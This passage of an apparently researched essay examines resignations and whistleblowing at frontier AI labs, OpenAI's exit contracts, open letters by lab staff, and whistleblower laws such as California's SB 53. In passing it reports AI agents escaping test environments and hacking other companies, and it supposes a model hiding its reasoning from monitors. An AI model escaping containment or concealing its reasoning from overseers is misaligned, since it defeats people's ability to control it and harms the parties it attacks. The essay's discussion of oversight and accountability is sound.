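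Zoë Hitzig, who had done research at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the same week. Her essay in the New York Times made a much more specific complaint, about the advertisements OpenAI was starting to show in ChatGPT. She wrote that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she feared that advertising revenue would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, so outsiders can watch whether it does both.

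Hitzig's argument hardly needs her resignation to support it, because advertisements are public and an economist who had never worked at OpenAI could have made the same case about incentives. Sharma's letter, by contrast, offers little besides the fact that he left. A resignation would be most valuable to outsiders if it combined a specific claim with knowledge that only an insider has, and neither Hitzig's nor Sharma's did.

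CNN and Tech Brew did not report any change at either company in response to the resignations. That same week, news came out that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, which was supposed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity. The team's leader said its research was wrapping up, and nothing connects the decision to Hitzig's resignation.

### Jacob Coxon in September 2026

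Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and was not on the safety staff. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He announced his departure on X on 8 September, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five days later the first post had 169 million views. Leike's resignation had reached about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

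Coxon gave up a fair amount by resigning. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't using the publicity to get a job at a competitor. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI too, so if the shares gave him any motive, it was to keep quiet. However, someone who leaves a company after four months gives up less, and has seen less, than someone who leaves after six years.

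His claims about Anthropic were milder than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to happen because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Because he was predicting misconduct rather than reporting it, outsiders had no incident to investigate.

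A week later he gave more specific answers on X. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), which cites Business Insider, he said that Anthropic had largely started the latest race to build AI that improves itself, because its leaders believed the race was inevitable. He added that OpenAI had dropped projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up. He also thought Anthropic's leaders were too suspicious of the Chinese and American governments to believe negotiation could work. Other people in the industry could confirm or dispute these claims about strategy.

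Unlike earlier resignations, Coxon's had corroboration from colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Nolan reported in September that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, had written in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Both men still worked for Anthropic, which was about to go public.

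But Hubinger and Marks mainly corroborated Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe. They are excellent witnesses to that, since they know what they and their colleagues think. It is harder to establish whether the belief is true, and the 10 per cent figure is Hubinger's personal estimate, not a measurement. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to the atmosphere inside the industry. On that view, Hubinger's agreement adds almost nothing, because he has been exposed to the same atmosphere.

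A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts is some evidence against Hamiel's explanation. Its typical respondent, a machine learning researcher, put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. So this much worry was already common in the field four years before Coxon resigned. Outsiders could already have known that experts thought extinction was possible, but they now learned that people with access to the latest models had become no calmer, and that Hubinger now expected the danger within ten years.

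### What followed Coxon's warning and what it caused

Members of Congress reacted within three days. By Friday dozens of them, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One Republican wanted a special session, and a Democratic senator proposed a select committee on AI. But the Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

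Some of this activity in Congress began before Coxon's posts. A month earlier, 51 House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, and had called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). After the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but paddo says Sanders was already drafting it. Coxon probably drew in members who had paid no attention to AI, but he is much less likely to have changed what members already committed to the issue were going to propose.

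On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind quickly agreed with him. All this happened within four days of Coxon's resignation, but the resignation alone probably didn't persuade them. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. A chief executive has an obvious reason not to credit an employee who has just resigned, but events earlier in the summer support his account. Both companies had paused some of their work after the break-ins, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that the companies' pauses were partly a response to the concerns behind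 that letter. Each signer gave up far less than Coxon did by resigning, but together they may have had more effect.

Coxon could still have affected the essay's timing or tone. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But any concession the essay made to Coxon was much less than he had asked for. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing development did not mean halting training.

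The effect on public attention is easier to establish. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge in attention to AI risk in the days after the posts, which the chief executives' statements then increased. Leike and Sharma had delivered the same message without this effect. paddo thinks the difference was that Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed, which is plausible. The summer's break-ins had also made the danger easier to imagine, and the Wall Street Journal had run an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post. With a single case, no one can separate these influences.

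Coxon's most direct effect may have been local. New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected to appear. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after their reports. Coxon could not have appeared as a former insider without resigning, though the council might have considered the same bills without him.

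### Other reasons for leaving

Most reasons for leaving a lab would apply whether or not its models were dangerous. The most commonly suspected reason is pay, which explains many of the moves between labs in 2025 and 2026 but not the departures of Coxon, who gave up shares, or Sharma. Burnout is harder to rule out, because an exhausted person may sincerely describe her exhaustion as concern about the world. Candela's return to programming shows that a person can also tire of a safety job without criticizing it.

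Disputes are common as well, and outsiders often can't tell who is right. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Two co-founders left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the same week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned. Their farewells were friendly, but Musk suggested that a reorganisation had required parting ways with some people. Newspapers covered all these departures in the same stories, which made it look as if many people were leaving out of alarm, though the xAI founders, at least, had given no safety reason.

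Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the staff of a company like OpenAI leave in a normal year. Of 30 safety staff, about four would then leave in eight months. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures over roughly that period of 2024, more than chance and ordinary turnover can explain. But the people who left shared more than their knowledge of the models. Kokotajlo said that the outcome of the November 2023 board crisis had "sealed the deal" for him, and that people focused on AGI safety had become increasingly marginal. A group that loses a fight over a company's direction is likely to leave whether or not it was right about the danger. The departures are therefore strong evidence that safety staff had lost influence at OpenAI, and weaker evidence that its models were dangerous.

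Outsiders who count resignations will underestimate how many people inside are worried, because some worried employees stay. Coxon resigned and Hubinger did not, though they apparently agree about the danger. They differ over the argument that if Anthropic stopped, a less careful company would develop the technology first. Hubinger's continued employment is no sign that he thinks the technology is safe.

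### An example with fifty employees

An invented example shows how these considerations combine and what changes without rival labs. Suppose 50 staff at a lab can tell, though not perfectly, whether its models are seriously dangerous, and outsiders initially put the chance of serious danger at 20 per cent. Each of the 50 decides independently whether to resign with a public warning. When there are rivals to join, each has a 10 per cent chance of resigning this way if the danger is real and a 2 per cent chance if it isn't. Without rivals, staff lose much more by resigning, and the probabilities fall to 1 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

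If outsiders hear no warning, they can work out the chance of danger from how likely silence was in each case. With rivals, the probability that all 50 keep quiet is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, if there is danger. If there is none, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance of danger after silence is then

(0.2 × 0.0052) ÷ (0.2 × 0.0052 + 0.8 × 0.364) ≈ 0.4 per cent

If nobody resigns, outsiders learn little about whether there is a danger. When the developer has no rivals, all 50 safety staff keep quiet 60.5 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 97.5 per cent of the time if it isn't. Their silence therefore lowers the chance of danger only from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent.

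More surprisingly, with rivals, exactly one resignation leaves the chance of danger at about 2 per cent, well below the starting point. This is because about five of the 50 staff would be expected to resign if the danger were real. The effect can be calculated using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. One person's warning has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 2 = 5 in favour of danger. Each colleague who keeps quiet has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, which is slight evidence against danger, but 49 of them together have a ratio of about 0.015. Multiplying this by 5 gives a combined ratio of about 0.08, so the silence of the others outweighs the warning.

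If the developer has no rivals, the one person's warning has a likelihood ratio of 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), and the silence of the other 49 reduces it only to about 12.5. The chance of danger then rises to 76 per cent. If the developer has rivals, it would take four resignations to raise it that far.

The larger ratio assumes that the absence of rivals reduces warnings from mistaken people by a much larger factor than warnings from people who are right. In this example, mistaken people warn 40 times less often without rivals, and people who are right warn 10 times less often. That would happen if people with weak evidence are the first to give up when the personal consequences of warning get worse. If both rates fall tenfold instead, to 1 per cent for people who are right and 0.2 per cent for mistaken people, one person's warning has a likelihood ratio of 5, the same as with rivals. The last column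 shows the results.

| Warnings heard | With rivals (10% and 2%) | Without rivals, mistaken warnings fall more (1% and 0.05%) | Without rivals, both fall equally (1% and 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 13% | 14% |
| Exactly one | 2% | 76% | 46% |
| Exactly two | 9% | 98% | 81% |

A single warning still counts for more than it did with rivals, but only because outsiders no longer expect several. Silence is almost as uninformative as before. Much of the gain from a single warning therefore depends on how mistaken staff behave, but the loss of information from silence does not.

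The theory of costly signals gives little support to the assumption that mistaken warnings fall more steeply. Having to make a large sacrifice deters people who are insincere or unsure, but not people who are certain and wrong. There may be many such people among those willing to give up a career. If mistaken warnings fell only to 0.5 per cent, a single warning would leave the chance of danger at 28 per cent.

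Even with the favourable assumption, outsiders are worse off overall without rivals. If they act whenever danger is more likely than not, they wait for four resignations when there are rivals, catching 75 per cent of real dangers and raising false alarms in 1.8 per cent of safe cases. Without rivals they act on one resignation, but catch only 39.5 per cent of real dangers and raise false alarms in 2.5 per cent of safe cases. If both resignation rates fall equally, they have to wait for two resignations and catch about 9 per cent of real dangers. Acting on one would mean intervening when the lab was probably safe, because the probability of danger would be only 46 per cent.

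Several resignations are also stronger evidence of danger if the people leaving reached their judgements independently. If one respected researcher resigns and persuades three friends to follow, outsiders have something closer to one judgement than four, and should not conclude that the chance of danger is 76 per cent. The same is true if all four relied on the same faulty test. Kokotajlo's remark that his colleagues gave up individually suggests some independence, though people who work together for years can hardly avoid influencing each other. Resignations also cluster when there is a rival lab, since someone who moves there may recruit former colleagues.

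The assumed fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent may also be too steep. Some researchers who believe the danger is real stay because they expect a less careful competitor to take the lead if their own lab slows down. Without a competitor, they would lose that reason to stay, and more might resign despite what they would lose by leaving. If each had a 5 per cent chance of resigning, a real danger would pass without any warning only about 8 per cent of the time. But researchers might equally stay because they think the only lab left is the only place where they can do any good.

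## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the contracts it opposed

Researchers who resign can explain their reasons to outsiders only if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign contracts giving up that freedom or lose company shares they had already earned. The contracts became public after one employee refused to sign. A few weeks later, staff of frontier labs published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

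### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees earned it gradually on a fixed schedule, and people in Silicon Valley normally regard vested equity, the part already earned, as theirs for good. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff couldn't sell on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised.

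Employees who left OpenAI received a separation letter giving them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. The release waived their legal claims against the company and included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it, and anyone who signed and later broke it could also lose their equity, according to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024).

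Five days after that story, Vox published many of the papers and described how OpenAI had used them. In two cases the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, OpenAI insisted on the original deadline. Most people signed. After one person declined and found a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, to exclude him from future tender offers. He would have kept his equity with hardly any way to sell it, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity away. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI the power to exclude people from tender offers and to cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

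A company that wants a departing employee to keep quiet usually offers extra severance pay, so it has to decide whose silence is worth buying. OpenAI instead threatened employees' vested equity, which they already owned. This cost the company nothing, so it could demand silence from everyone, including people with little to reveal. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

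The agreements did little to stop employees from leaving, since those who signed and stayed quiet kept their equity. In Hirschman's terms, the agreements penalised voice (speaking out) but not exit (leaving). A rival lab could have helped by paying a recruit enough to replace the equity she would lose by refusing to sign. But that money would have bought her freedom to criticise a competitor, which most employers value less than her work.

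Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could also take silence as stronger evidence of safety than it was. In the earlier example with fifty employees and rival labs, silence lowered the estimated chance of danger from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent. If a gag makes four in five of the people who would have warned leave silently instead, each employee's chance of warning falls from 10 to 2 per cent if the danger is real, and from 2 to 0.4 per cent if it isn't. Silence should then lower the estimated chance of danger only to about 10 per cent, but outsiders who don't know about the gag will still put it at 0.4 per cent.

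### Kokotajlo's refusal and what OpenAI withdrew

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo said in a New York Times story, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

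Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million. On the forum LessWrong, he guessed that it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $300,000 without it. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he didn't yet know what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so his refusal left him free to give opinions about the company but not to publish its secrets.

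Piper's story appeared on Friday 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday Altman apologised and wrote that he hadn't known about the provision. His signature was on the incorporation documents, dated April 2023, but that doesn't prove he knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story.

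On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Under those terms Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it released former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people with their own lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual provision, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

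OpenAI also gave up its non-solicitation terms, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post. Such terms usually stop people from recruiting former colleagues, and a researcher who joins a rival does the old employer more damage if others follow. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked. The spokesperson said the company did not expect this to change, but that statement did not promise that OpenAI would never exclude a critic.

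OpenAI had used these terms for five years and dropped most of them within a week of publication. Vox's sources described an uproar among current staff, who also had equity at stake. Competition for recruits may have added to the pressure, because a researcher choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic could now ask both what would happen to her shares if she left. If one actor controlled frontier AI, she would have no other offer to compare.

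### What the letter of 4 June 2024 asked for

Less than two weeks later, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) set out a general case for letting lab staff speak. AI companies know things that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not think that unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, were enough to overcome those reasons. So as long as governments don't oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public.

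However, confidentiality agreements prevented these employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help much because it concentrates on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The signatories therefore asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism through a person's vested equity.
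2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

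Only the last of these would let an employee make confidential information public, and the signatories said staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, staff should remain free to go to the public but should not release more than necessary. This gives a company that dislikes leaks a reason to create such a process.

The condition leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. A company may think that a hotline is enough and that rejecting a complaint resolves it, while the person who complained disagrees on both points. The signatories proposed no referee, so an employee who published in good faith could still have to argue with her employer's lawyers about whether the condition was met. Anonymity is also hard to provide where it matters most. If only five people have seen a worrying test result, a manager who hears of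 a complaint about it can probably guess who made it.

### Who signed, and who gave a name

Thirteen people signed the letter. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it, but not as lab employees.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Serving OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Serving Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

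Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which would happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the six anonymous signatories were chosen at random from the thirteen. Kokotajlo explained that they feared retaliation from the company. This fits the premise that people need some independence from an employer before they can criticise it openly.

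Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working at a frontier lab. He risked less than an OpenAI employee would have, because although the letter was addressed to every AI company, most of the recent complaints were about OpenAI, and eleven of the signatories came from there. Two former OpenAI employees withheld their names, so leaving a lab evidently doesn't make everyone independent of it. They may have had equity they hoped to sell, or worried about future employers in a small field.

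The letter doesn't show how widespread these worries were, because its thirteen signatories chose to sign. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the November 2023 board crisis, so the four signatories who still worked there would have been about one in 200. The rest may have disagreed, never heard of the letter, or agreed but been too afraid to sign even anonymously. The letter also doesn't establish that Google was the more tolerant employer, although one current Google employee signed by name and no current OpenAI employee did.

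Some former employees later criticised OpenAI under their own names. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, and one, Todor Markov, called Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "a person of low integrity". Markov also accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew about OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Readers may discount the accusation for that reason, but it is hard to imagine a current OpenAI employee making it.

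### OpenAI's reply and the case for confidentiality

In response to the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Held also told the New York Times that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline partly met the demand for an anonymous channel, but the signatories wanted one that reached regulators and an independent organisation, with anonymity they could verify themselves.

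Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A company that spends billions on a training method will want to stop employees from giving it to competitors, who might be less careful. Safety staff should also find the security argument persuasive, because a detailed public account of how a model broke out of its test environment could help someone build another that does the same, or attack unrepaired systems. Teams depend on confidentiality too. If researchers expect colleagues to publish internal messages, they will write less frankly and invite fewer people to meetings, and safety staff may be the first left out.

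Executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that the company will become unmanageable. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that these fears are reasonable. The signatories had already conceded much of this by making the protection of trade secrets a condition of open criticism.

None of these reasons supports a non-disparagement agreement. A former employee can call her old employer reckless without revealing a training method. Several people in the LessWrong discussion made the same distinction between confidentiality and non-disparagement. One had signed ordinary non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI at least three times and thought them perfectly reasonable, but thought that anyone who had secretly promised not to criticise a lab should be ineligible for jobs in which people might take silence about the lab as approval. Another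 replied that even ordinary agreements silence people in practice, because someone who isn't sure what she may say tends to say nothing. A company can reduce that problem with little effort by telling staff in writing what they are free to discuss.

### What became of the four demands by late 2026

The labs have made the most progress on giving up non-disparagement agreements, but OpenAI had done most of this before the letter appeared. Meta, by contrast, enforced an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, to stop her from promoting her book criticizing the company. When she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she said nothing whenever the conversation approached Facebook. Her book is not about frontier AI, but Meta's safety staff will have noticed how the company treated her.

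Progress on anonymous channels is harder to judge because most labs keep their procedures private. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and in October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer found that the policy offered few specific protections. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute, so employees might reasonably want someone else to read reports about their own managers.

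The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six labs and lists only OpenAI's policy as public. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish one too. According to AIWI's ratings, none of the six discloses what happens to reports, such as how many it receives or how many of the people who made them later left. By comparison, in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI rates only openness, so a lab can score well by publishing a bad policy.

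A separate review, AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, compared what seven labs disclose about their procedures and found wide differences in what staff may report, how far the company protects them and how independent the reviewers are. Staff may not trust the procedures. Insiders told AIWI that they expected a report to achieve nothing or to bring subtle penalties, and one former employee said that managers were automatically notified when somebody took the training on whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably warier than their colleagues. Still, staff who expect to be punished for using a channel won't report many concerns through it, even if they are wrong.

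As part of its campaign, AIWI asked one company's employees whether they supported better channels. The company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop or face legal action. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Without the company's name or its side of the story, outsiders can conclude only that at least one AI company was willing to threaten an organisation much like the independent body the 2024 signatories wanted staff to be able to consult.

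Open criticism has become more common. In February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Because a competitor had already accepted those limits, it was harder for their own employers to call the idea impractical. Under a single controller, staff could make the same demand but would have no competitor to cite as an example.

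But many people who report safety problems still do so anonymously. Of the 22 whistleblower cases AIWI has collected from AI and technology companies, 16 are anonymous reports about safety risks and leadership at frontier labs between March 2025 and February 2026. The collection isn't a representative sample, and people who contact a charity for help may be more likely than others to want to hide their names.

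The letter's demand that labs tolerate the publication of confidential information as a last resort has apparently made the least progress. The people who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI to a reporter in late 2026 did so anonymously, which is consistent with fearing punishment from their employers. Legislators have taken up parts of the letter that companies did not, most notably in California's SB 53.

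### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff of several frontier labs published a much larger open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (Allwork.Space, *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort*, 2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed. They wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

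*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 867 (about 76 per cent) signed by name, compared with one in five of the serving staff who signed in 2024. Nanda, still at Google, signed by name again. So did Daniel M. Ziegler, now at Anthropic, who appears to be the former OpenAI employee of that name who signed the 2024 letter.

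Signing the 2026 letter carried less risk than signing the 2024 one, so the comparison does not show that lab employees had become braver. The 2024 signatories criticised their employers and asked them to give up some control over what staff could say. The 2026 signatories blamed competition and asked a government for tools that would apply to every lab equally. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and his counterpart at Meta, Shengjia Zhao. An Anthropic engineer who signed alongside her chief executive was taking little risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter themselves.

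The 267 anonymous signatures are harder to explain. Some people may have wanted to avoid online abuse, or may dislike signing things publicly. Others may have doubted that their managers shared Amodei's view. If almost a quarter of signatories withheld their names from a letter that two leading labs supported, a letter criticising those labs would presumably have attracted fewer names.

Most lab employees did not sign either. Using LinkedIn's approximate staff numbers, Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The blogger thezvi quoted these percentages in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and observed that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed, and that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent. Anthropic's share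 could be higher because its staff are more worried or because they felt safer signing after their chief executive had, and the percentages don't show which.

The letter won this support partly by leaving things out. thezvi thought it went about as far as it could while still getting so many senior people to sign, and praised it for not spelling out the threat of extinction and for asking only for preparations. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of that threat, objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems when many signatories meant something far worse. Both points seem right. A broad letter can show a government that concern is common across competing labs, but not what any one lab has done wrong.

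Jacob Coxon signed by name while he was still at Anthropic, six weeks before he resigned.

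## What the law protects and where it stops

OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clause voluntarily, and a company can usually reverse such a decision, whereas a statute binds the company until legislators repeal it. But under the usual American rule, called employment at will, a company may dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that particular reason. A whistleblowing law adds one more forbidden reason, so a researcher who loses her job has to show that the statute covers her case before a court will consider whether the company treated her fairly.

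Whether the law protects a whistleblower depends on five questions: whom it covers, what they may report, to whom they may report it, what they get if the employer retaliates, and who enforces the rules. One unfavourable answer can defeat her claim. Even if she finds exactly the kind of danger that legislators had in mind, she may have no claim if she is a contractor and the law covers only employees, or if she tells a journalist and the law protects only reports to officials.

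### Dangers that are not yet illegal

Most American states still protect only reports of illegal acts, as the right-to-warn signatories complained in 2024. That works well enough for fraud or toxic dumping, which the law already forbids. But Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous AI model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. A company may have no clear obligation to publish an alarming test result if it involves no data breach and does not affect investors or consumers. If a researcher learns that an unreleased model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it, and her managers keep training it, she has probably not seen anyone break the law.

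Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss the break-in at Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who noticed beforehand that the model could get out of its test environment and told a government body. After the break-in, she could have reported unauthorised access to another company's computers, which is illegal, but too late to prevent it.

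The narrower rule has some advantages. A judge can usually decide whether an act was illegal, but has little basis for deciding whether a training method is dangerous. Employers also know in advance what their staff may disclose. Informed people disagree so widely about the dangers of AI that a law protecting every reasonable belief about danger may protect a great many reports. However, most of these laws protect reports to officials and managers, not publication, so a mistaken report need not make a lab's secrets public.

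Legislators can protect earlier warnings in two ways. They can protect reports of danger even if no one has broken the law, as New York does. Or they can give labs safety duties, so that an employee who reports a neglected danger is reporting a violation of the law. The European Union relies on duties. California uses both, but applies the first to only some employees and dangers.

### California's SB 53

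SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Any employee may report that such a company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself, but only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the people assigned to catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide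 which reading applies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably have fallen outside the definition.

SB 53 does not protect contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill's coverage, according to a California Assembly analysis. The omission matters because, as LawAI notes, labs often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

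The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Even a very large cyberattack doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out.

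The threshold depends on how bad the accident could be, not on the expected number of victims. A flaw that is almost certain to kill 40 people falls below it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 5,000 people, an expected five deaths, might meet it if a court thought such a chance "material". The law sets no minimum probability, so an employee has to guess what would count before she reports a risk. LawAI expects this to deter employees from reporting, since the risks of AI are new and hard to quantify. Even the Hugging Face break-in would not clearly qualify. AI agents carried it out without human direction, but nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. An employee who reported it as a danger would have to argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse.

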